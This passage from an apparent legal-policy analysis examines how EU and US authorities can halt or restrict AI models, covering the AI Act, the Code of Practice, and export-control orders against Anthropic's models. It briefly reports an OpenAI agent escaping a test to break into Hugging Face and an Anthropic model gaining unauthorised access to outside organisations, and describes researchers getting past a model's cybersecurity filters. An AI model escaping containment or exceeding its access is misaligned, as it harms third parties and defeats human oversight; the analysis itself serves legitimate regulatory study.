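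This is the closest existing model for a duty to keep a shutdown capability for AI, mainly because the regulation also covers what the firm needs to use it. The firm must be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, so that it can stop one without stopping everything. Its compliance staff must be able to reach the people with access to the kill function at all times. Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. As a backup, a companion regulation, 2017/584, requires the trading venue to be able to cancel a firm's orders when the firm cannot do so itself, or after a regulator has suspended it.

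An equivalent rule for AI agents might require a developer to cancel all of an agent's pending tasks, revoke its access to other systems, and know which customer started each task. Stopping an agent would not recover a file it had already sent, just as cancelling orders under the trading rule does not reverse trades already made.

Trading is an easier setting, though. Orders pass through fairly few venues that all keep records, and a cancelled order seldom hurts anyone but the firm. Hospitals or power companies that depended on a model might suffer serious harm if it suddenly stopped.

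### Blocking Grok

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Most of the victims were women, and some were children. Malaysia's communications regulator sent the companies notices on 3 and 8 January 2026 and found their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report the images. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia the next day, and the Philippines within a week.

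These governments acted under their laws on online content, which let them restrict access from inside the country even when a foreign company does not cooperate. Users can easily get around such a block with a virtual private network, but it was enough to get the companies to negotiate. In mid-January, X said it had stopped Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Malaysia and the Philippines restored access later that month, and Indonesia did so on 1 February, on condition that the companies kept their promises.

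Grok is built on a general-purpose model, and most of its use had nothing to do with these images. The three Asian governments could not switch off just one of its functions from outside, so they blocked the whole chatbot until its owner changed it. California, by contrast, could take Waymo off freeways without stopping the rest of its service.

### How the halts compare

The table gives the time from the event that prompted each halt to the halt itself.

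| Case | Trigger | Time to the halt | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, California | Crash that injured a pedestrian | 22 days | Never |
| Waymo, California | Three cars in a closed lane | 6 days | Still off freeways at the end of November 2026 |
| ChatGPT, Italy | Data leak | 10 days | 29 days after the order |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Request for information, then an inadequate reply | 2 days | No agreed return in the weeks after the order |
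| Meta, Brazil | New privacy policy | 6 days | 59 days after the order, with limits |
| Grok, Malaysia | First notice to the companies | 8 days | 12 days after the block |
| Rite Aid, United States | False matches up to 2020 | More than 3 years | Not before the five-year ban ends |

These figures depend on when the count starts. Waymo's cars had been entering closed lanes since October, for example, and counting from then would make the interval closer to six weeks. But the gap between the FTC and the other authorities is too large to be due to the choice of starting date. The faster authorities could all act on a preliminary finding and hear the company's full case afterwards, while the FTC first needed a settlement or a judgment.

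Every product in the table had an identifiable operator that could change or end the service, and every authority had a legal basis for acting, such as a permit requirement, a rule on personal data or a law on content. In most cases the authority also objected to a specific use. With a general-purpose model, one or more of these conditions is often missing. Its developer may not need a permit to release it, and can truthfully say that it has no particular use in mind. Data protection law would not give an authority grounds to stop a model that helped people design weapons but handled personal data properly. Newer rules such as the EU AI Act and older ones such as US export controls can provide a legal basis in some of these cases.

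An open-weight model may not have a single operator either. The Garante's order against DeepSeek applied to the two companies behind the chatbot. DeepSeek had also published the weights of its models, and the order did not affect an Italian's ability to download them and run the models at home without sending the companies any data.

Regulators may also find it harder to detect the problem that would justify stopping a general-purpose model. People outside the companies could see the crash, the leaked chat titles and the sexualised images. But a model's ability to help with a cyberattack may appear first in the developer's own tests, and an authority that waits for public evidence might see nothing until someone has carried out the attack. The FDA avoids this problem by demanding evidence before release, which it can do because each device has a stated purpose. The IDx-DR trial, for example,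 tested one diagnosis in one group of patients. Nobody has designed a comparable trial for a model that people can use for almost anything, so an authority that wanted to refuse such a model would first have to decide which dangers to test for.

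## What can European authorities stop under the AI Act?

The EU AI Act gives European authorities broad powers to order AI off the market and much narrower powers to block it before release. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, whatever its customers use it for. But developers do not need the Commission's consent to release one. The Act's main rules for AI with a specific purpose do not apply yet.

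Those rules cover systems the Act calls high-risk. Annex III lists eight areas where AI is normally high-risk, including biometrics, education, hiring and policing. AI is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a lift or medical device, that needs outside inspection under the laws listed in Annex I. The rules were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems and August 2027 for Annex I products. In July 2026 the EU postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 through the Digital Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

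The Omnibus also added two bans and gave new powers to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act. Most of the Act's stopping provisions are in Articles 9, 14, 20, 26, 79 to 82, 92, 93 and 101, and the Omnibus did not change the wording of those articles, as the complete text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

### Before release

Article 5 has banned eight practices since February 2025, including social scoring, building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs, and inferring employees' emotions at work. The legislature has already decided to refuse these practices, so an authority has to show only that a system does what the article describes.

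The two new bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, cover AI that produces sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A company may not market a system made for that purpose. It also may not market a more general system that lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if users can reliably produce such material with it without much technical effort. Whether an image generator is lawful can therefore depend on its safeguards. Grok would probably have been banned under these rules in January 2026, when the Asian governments blocked it, and X's later restrictions might have made it lawful again.

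Article 5 also contains a true approval requirement, though it covers a use of AI rather than a product. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person. Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, police can start without authorisation and apply for it within 24 hours, but if it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the results.

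The test for high-risk systems is more general. Under Article 9, the provider (the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name) must reduce the system's risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". A provider that cannot do this does not comply with the Act and may not sell the system. Article 9 therefore imposes a duty not to proceed as part of an ordinary risk management procedure of the kind Kaminski criticises.

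The Act gives no figure for acceptable risk, and the provider is the first to judge what is acceptable. Article 9 also limits the risk management procedure to risks that design, development or technical information can reasonably reduce or eliminate. Read literally, this excludes a danger that no safeguard can reduce, which is the kind that most clearly calls for a refusal. A court might avoid that result because the "overall residual risk" must also be acceptable, but a provider could still argue that the wording excludes such dangers.

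Article 43 governs conformity assessment, the process of showing that a system meets the requirements, and determines whether anyone checks the provider's judgement before release. In seven of the eight Annex III areas, the provider always assesses itself. It reviews its own documents and quality controls, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. A company can therefore sell software that screens job applicants or grades exams without anyone else's approval.

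The exception is biometrics, where the provider must go to a notified body, an outside assessor authorised by a member state, unless the provider has fully applied official European standards or specifications that cover the requirements. If no such standards or specifications exist when the rules start, outside assessment will be compulsory. A notified body that finds a system does not meet the requirements must refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The notified body can also suspend or withdraw a certificate later.

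Most notified bodies are private, but public authorities have the power to refuse in two situations. If the police, immigration authorities or EU institutions will use a biometric system, the authority that supervises them takes the notified body's place. The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for outside assessments of systems under its supervision, which notified bodies carry out on its behalf. These systems could include emotion recognition software that a model developer builds on its own model.

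For Annex I products, the assessor checks the AI as part of the normal inspection. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid outside inspection by following European standards. The Omnibus keeps that option for manufacturers that also follow standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements. AI in cars and aircraft falls almost entirely outside these provisions because separate laws govern it. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same category.

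### After release

Several people and organisations are allowed or required to stop a high-risk system once it is in use. Suppose an employer uses a program to rank job applicants and notices that it rejects nearly everyone over 50.

Article 14 requires the provider to give the person overseeing the program a "stop" button, and also to let that person override the program's output or decide not to use it. The provider must supply these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and they don't help if the person doesn't notice the pattern. Once the employer notices it, Article 26 requires the employer to suspend use and tell the provider and the authority, because the pattern suggests a threat to applicants' fundamental rights.

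Other employers can keep using the system until they have the same concern or the provider acts. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant must immediately correct it or act "to withdraw it, to disable it, or to recall it, as appropriate". Because this duty depends on a breach of the Act, a provider that believes its system complies must investigate the risk and inform the authorities but does not have to stop selling it.

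If the provider does nothing, the case passes to a market surveillance authority, the national body that polices product safety. Under Article 79, the authority must evaluate any AI system that it has sufficient reason to think presents a risk. If the system breaks the rules, the authority must require the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company does not, the authority must prohibit or restrict the system in its country, or withdraw or recall it.

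A national halt can extend to the whole EU. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states, which have three months to object. If nobody objects, the measure stands and the other countries must take restrictive measures too. If there is an objection, the Commission has six months from the notification, under Article 81, to decide whether the measure was justified. For banned practices, the limits are 30 days to object and 60 days to decide. The halt can remain in force in the first country during the dispute.

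A provider may decide that its system is not high-risk, even though it falls within an Annex III area, because it does only a minor task. Under Article 80, the authority can reject that classification and order the provider to comply.

Article 82 goes further by covering high-risk systems that comply with the Act. If an authority finds that such a system still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, it must require the company to take "all appropriate measures" to ensure that the system no longer presents that risk. The article does not mention a ban at this point, but if no repair works, the company would have to withdraw the system to meet the order. A regulator can therefore revisit the provider's judgment about what risk is acceptable. The power is limited to high-risk systems, so it does not cover an ordinary chatbot that complies with the Act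 but turns out to be dangerous.

By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which body would act as their single contact point for market surveillance, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The Omnibus moved oversight of some of the most widely used AI products from national authorities to the AI Office. The Office now has exclusive responsibility under the Act for most systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and for AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. It has all the powers of a market surveillance authority over them, which under EU product law include ordering a company to withdraw a product immediately or even make it inoperable.

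A company that ignores the AI Office's orders can face a penalty of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with annual revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is about €2.7 million a day.

The procedure could be slow. Before finding a breach, the AI Office must send the company its preliminary findings, and it may accept binding commitments instead of issuing an order. A national authority that wants action against ChatGPT under the AI Act must ask the AI Office, which can take four months to say whether it will use its powers. Italy's Garante stopped ChatGPT within ten days under data protection law, and the Omnibus does not change that power.

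### General-purpose models

The Act regulates models separately from the products that companies build with them. It imposes the heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft.

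Shortly before the Commission gained its enforcement powers, its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said in *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* that advanced models must be evaluated before they reach the EU market. The provider is responsible for this evaluation, and the Act does not require the Commission to approve the result before the model is released.

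Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the provider's documents are not enough to establish whether the provider has complied, or to investigate a systemic risk. The implementing rules, which the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces, let it demand deep access, which can include the source code, the weights, the computers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state during a conversation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing.

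Article 93 contains the power to halt deployment. The Commission may "request" that a provider comply with its basic duties, mitigate a risk, limit the model's availability, or take it off the market by withdrawal or recall. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it under Article 101, up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can demand mitigation only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk". A recall is much more drastic, but the article requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". In practice the Commission would want at least as much evidence for a recall as for mitigation, because a court would review whether the order was proportionate.

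It is also unclear what recalling a model involves. The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, as shown in the amended text set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the model is open-weight, the Commission would have to decide how much the developer must do about copies that people have already downloaded.

Normally a company has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure. The implementing rules, in force since 10 August 2026, let the Commission act faster in urgent cases. If there is a risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. The example in the rules is keeping a model off the market based on a provisional finding that the provider has broken the Act.

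This would suit the case of the model that users exploit for hacking two weeks after release. The Commission could provisionally find that the company had failed to mitigate a systemic risk, and suspend the model without the wait for losses to grow that might occur under the AI Kill Switch Act. It would still have to identify a breach. A company that had done everything Article 55 requires could argue that an unforeseen danger is not an infringement. If that argument succeeded, the Commission would be left with the slower route under Article 93.

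Read naturally, the power to suspend a model also covers models that are not yet on sale, which makes it the closest the Commission has to a power to refuse deployment. A developer could object that it cannot have broken rules that do not apply until release. It could also argue that Article 101 lets the Commission adopt procedural rules for fining companies, and that a power to suspend a model is more than procedure. The Commission could answer the second objection by pointing to Article 93, which already allows it to restrict a model.

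### The Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025, sets out when a developer should hold a model back, which Article 55 does not do. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts adherence as a way to demonstrate compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

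Under that chapter, a signatory must consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. For each, the signatory normally defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. It then explains which results would make the risk unacceptable and leaves a safety margin.

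Under the commitment, the company may proceed with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risk is acceptable. If the risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must make it acceptable before continuing. As necessary, it must keep the model off the market, or restrict, withdraw or recall it. It must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

The code's rule on when not to proceed is a more explicit stopping condition than any in the Act. But each signatory defines its own risk tiers, as companies do under the NIST framework. Unlike those companies, signatories must send the AI Office their framework and a report on each model. The office can question a lenient limit and, since August 2026, open an evaluation, but a company does not need the office to approve the report before releasing the model. A developer that has not signed the code must satisfy Article 55 in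 some other way and does not have to adopt the code's rule on when not to proceed.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The lawyer Andreas Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

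Two incidents that summer made a halt a more concrete possibility. An OpenAI agent escaped from a test and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

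Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It asked leading developers, among other things, whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. On 9 October the Commission also convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers on loss of control (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). These advisers can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, and such an alert is one of the grounds for an evaluation.

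In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). More than four months after its powers began, and longer after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission is still deciding whether to investigate and has not restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model.

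One reason may be a shortage of staff. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Virkkunen has promised more capacity to test models, especially for cybersecurity, but aims to have it working only by 2027. Until then the Commission will depend heavily on what developers tell it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

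### Which powers apply now

| Provision | What it does | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5, original bans | Prohibits eight practices | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Article 5, new bans | Prohibits AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | Since 2 December 2026 |
| Articles 79 and 81 | Let national authorities order a non-compliant system off the market, and extend the halt across the EU | Since 2 August 2026, for the rules already in force |
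| Articles 75 to 75d | Give the AI Office similar powers over products such as ChatGPT | Since 2 August 2026, for the rules already in force |
| Articles 92, 93 and 101 | Let the Commission evaluate, restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine its provider | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | Lets the Commission order urgent interim measures against a model | Since 10 August 2026 |
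| Articles 9, 14, 20, 26, 43 and 82, for Annex III uses | Acceptable-risk test, stop button, duties to suspend or recall, conformity assessment, and orders against compliant systems | From 2 December 2027 |
| The same articles, for Annex I products | The same | From 2 August 2028 |

The Omnibus does not postpone Articles 43 and 82, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules defining those systems do not apply yet. For the same reason, authorities can for now use Article 79 for little beyond enforcing the bans and the duties to label AI content and tell people when they are dealing with a machine. A hospital or employer whose AI system causes harm in 2027 will not yet have a duty under the Act to suspend it. Developers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

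### Models used only inside the company

The duties on models begin when a provider places a model on the market, which the Act defines as first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". A company that lets only its own staff use a model does not supply it to anyone. For AI systems, but not models, the Act has a second starting point, "putting into service", which includes a company's own use within the EU. A laboratory that built an unreleased model into a coding tool for its engineers might therefore have put a system into service if the engineers were in Paris, but would not have if they were in San Francisco.

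Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, narrows the gap a little. It exempts a company's own model from the rules if the company uses it for purely internal processes that are "not essential for providing a product or a service to third parties" and do not affect people's rights. This implies that other internal uses may count as placing the model on the market, and the Commission adopted this reading in its 2025 guidelines. An unreleased model that screens every request to a public chatbot would probably be covered by the rules, but one that only helps researchers design its successor probably would not, although it could pose serious risks if it escaped human control. The Commission's reading is open to challenge, because recitals help courts to interpret a law but cannot extend it.

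The summer's incidents raise the same problem, since both happened during testing. Article 2 excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its release, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exclusion covers the incidents. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

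The exclusion covers only the period before release, so it does not apply if the models were already on the EU market at the time. Cornelißen reports that the Commission would not say which versions are available in the EU. A separate exclusion, for AI made solely for scientific research, would be hard to claim for a model that a company intends to sell.

The Commission could also argue that the Article 2 exclusion does not apply, because it does not cover "testing in real world conditions" and an agent that attacks a real company is plainly operating outside the laboratory. But the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system's intended purpose, and neither developer intended its model to break into other organisations. If the models were unreleased, the lawyers therefore have the stronger argument on the present text. The Commission could still examine how each company protects the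 models it sells, and threaten to restrict those, but that would not stop an unreleased model from running.

### Training

The Act gives no authority a clear power to halt the training of a new model. Article 93 covers a model's availability on the market, and Article 2 excludes development before release. The Commission may still know about a training run before it ends, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold for systemic risk. But the Act does not explicitly require the provider to wait for an answer before continuing training.

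The best argument for a wider power rests on Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run. This could justify an order to stop training an updated version of a model already on the market if the training itself created the danger. The exclusion in Article 2 makes such an order hard to justify for an unreleased model. Data protection law allows only the limited kind of order that Brazil used against Meta.

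Only the Code of Practice directly addresses halting development. Its signatories promise not to continue development while the risk is unacceptable, but each developer decides when the risk is unacceptable. If a developer broke this promise before release, the Commission could fine it only by showing that it had also broken the Act, and the developer would again rely on Article 2.

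## Can the US government stop a model under existing law?

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, but its government has stopped a general-purpose model that was on the market, which the European Commission has not done. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

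The department relied on export controls, which are meant to keep weapons, sensitive goods and technical knowledge away from foreign adversaries. It is doubtful that they cover a person who types a question into a chatbot. A lawsuit that raised this point ended without a ruling.

### Three days after launch

Anthropic released Fable and Mythos, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable was for the general public and had filters that blocked many cybersecurity requests. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anyone who got past Fable's filters might therefore be able to use abilities that Anthropic had meant only for those partners.

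Researchers at Amazon found a way past at least some of Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of their report, but accounts differ on what happened next.

Rozenshtein relays the government's side as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Sacks said that the technique made a cyber weapon usable, that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* adds that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos.

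Anthropic thought the technique was trivial. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique amounted to asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. When Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit.

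These tests are good evidence that the Amazon demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence about what the same technique might have extracted with more effort, which was the government's concern. The government's evidence is hard to assess. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an official evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and new safeguards for Fable and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

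The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had signed it and gave no reasons for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and breaking export control law can be a crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years. The company disabled both models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, that evening. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, which had been testing the models, was among those who lost access.

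Commerce lifted the order in two stages. On 26 June, after evaluating "diversion risks" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026), it let Anthropic provide Mythos to a list of trusted American organisations, including their foreign employees. On 30 June it removed the remaining controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

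The settlement covered more than the flaw that had prompted the order. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw Lutnick's letter, reported that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable new models and computing power for their research. No federal law required a developer to do any of this. The government used a halt to obtain something close to a conditional licence.

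### A licence requirement for one company

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Commerce Department to control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Most exports need no licence, but BIS can require a single company to get one for certain transactions by sending it an "is informed" letter. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation.

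BIS has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) treats the tool as familiar but the breadth of this order as unprecedented. The letter covered every destination and every foreign person, and would remain in force until BIS revised or rescinded it. Anthropic could apply for licences through the bureau's usual online portal, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

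Formally, Commerce had imposed an approval requirement. But because the models were already in use and Anthropic had no licence, the requirement worked as a halt order. Commerce did not have to wait for harm before acting.

Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Under the same section, the government identifies those technologies through an interagency process with public notice and comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process. Kessler later testified that the order had gone through no interagency review and needed none. He said other departments must review licence applications but do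 not have to approve "is informed" letters. That may be true of the letters in general, but it does not explain how these models came to be identified under that section.

The second provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported cyber abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about those services. But the firm knows of no precedent for using the provision against every foreigner in every country. Commerce could reply that a narrower order would not have worked because a Chinese agent can easily pose as a Canadian customer online, though Lutnick did not make that argument in the letter.

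The order applied to foreigners in the United States through the deemed-export rule. Under this rule, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there has exported it to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

Export controls therefore restrict who may use a model but leave Americans free to use it. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have kept its American customers, so the same order would have had a much smaller effect. Commerce also could not easily use this law against a model whose main danger was that Americans would misuse it at home or that it would escape its developer's control.

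### Is a question to a chatbot an export?

The answer depends on what Commerce thinks Anthropic was exporting. There are three candidates:

| Supposed export | Argument for control | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | They are the technology itself. | Customers of a hosted model never receive them. |
| Some of the model's answers | Instructions for a cyberattack could count as controlled technology. | Most answers contain nothing of the kind. |
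| Access to the running model | With enough questions, a user can copy some of the model's abilities. | BIS has long held that remote use of software is not an export. |

A control on the weights would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign engineers. Rozenshtein notes that the company might have needed some of them to fix the flaw.

He thinks the model's answers provide a stronger legal basis. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, so working instructions for an attack might qualify, and a user certainly receives them. This would justify blocking dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop such answers, which depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

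Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. The letter fits his theory poorly, because Lutnick named the two models as a whole and identified no controlled item that their answers might help someone build. The order therefore depends on access to the models counting as an export, which Rozenshtein doubted.

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, sets out the case against that view. A deemed export requires a release of technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Fable's users send prompts and get replies, but never see the weights, architecture or source code. BIS took a similar position on cloud software in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website when it sent the letter.

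The essay expects Commerce to respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's replies to a huge number of questions. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. But the regulations already deal with a similar problem in ordinary software. An expert can, with difficulty, reconstruct some of the source code that programmers write from object code, the translated form that a computer runs. Yet giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. Distillation may be easier than that reconstruction, and a court might accept this as a reason to treat it differently. But distillation would also be a reason to restrict every leading hosted model, and Commerce had restricted only Anthropic's.

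The objectors have the better argument under the existing text. Their argument would be even stronger if the model were open-weight, because the regulations exclude software and technology that the owner has already published. Commerce therefore probably has no power over published weights.

Congress has considered closing the gap. The Remote Access Security Act would require foreign entities to have a licence before using controlled items over a network, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026). The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it was still with the Senate Banking Committee in August. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes restate a power that an agency already has, and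 courts give little weight to bills that have not become law. Even if the bill passed, it might not settle the matter, because it would apply to controlled items and no entry on the public control list clearly covers a model like Fable. The Biden administration created an entry for model weights in January 2025, but BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

BIS formally repealed that rule on 16 November 2026, when it issued new controls on advanced chips. The law firm Wiley Rein describes them in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The licence applies to the shipment of the chips, so BIS did not have to treat remote access itself as the export.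 The firm concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud services without entirely abandoning it. The rule deals with renting computing power, which is different from asking a hosted model a question.

A court might have settled the question last summer. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government to have the order set aside, arguing that it exceeded the Export Control Reform Act. Legion had built its platform on Anthropic's models, and its developers included Canadians working in Canada. A week later Commerce lifted the controls and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Anthropic never sued over the order. A company in its position may well prefer to negotiate, because a lawsuit could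 take longer than the halt and would antagonise the officials who can end the halt.

### Emergency and wartime powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. It suits hosted models better than export controls do in one respect, because it can cover services. The Treasury already uses it to keep certain cloud services from Russia. But Congress has barred the President from using the Act to restrict "informational materials", such as books and films, and a chatbot's answers might fall into that category, an argument Legion made in its complaint. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

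The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the President powers over industry for the sake of national defence, though Congress must periodically renew most of them. The President can require a company to put government contracts ahead of other work, and can allocate materials, services and facilities. The Act does not authorize the President to declare a product unsafe. The closest equivalent to halting a model would be an order giving the developer's computing capacity to someone else, and the developer could object that the Act is meant to secure supplies rather than block a product. In 2023 President Biden used the Act in an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

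The government can also stop its own use of a model. Early in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation prevents contractors from using the company's AI in their military work, but everyone else can still use it.

### Requests to the companies

Ten days before the Fable order, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for releasing advanced models. A developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, and the two can then choose "trusted partners" to receive it first. If officials find a problem during that time, the order does not give them the power to block the release.

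The Fable case made this voluntary process harder to decline. In July, Ami Bera, a Democratic congressman, asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process. OpenAI had already delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 26 June, while Fable was still offline, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and described the restriction as a short-term step. Because the delay was made at the government's request, officials did not have to cite a statute and OpenAI had no decision to appeal.

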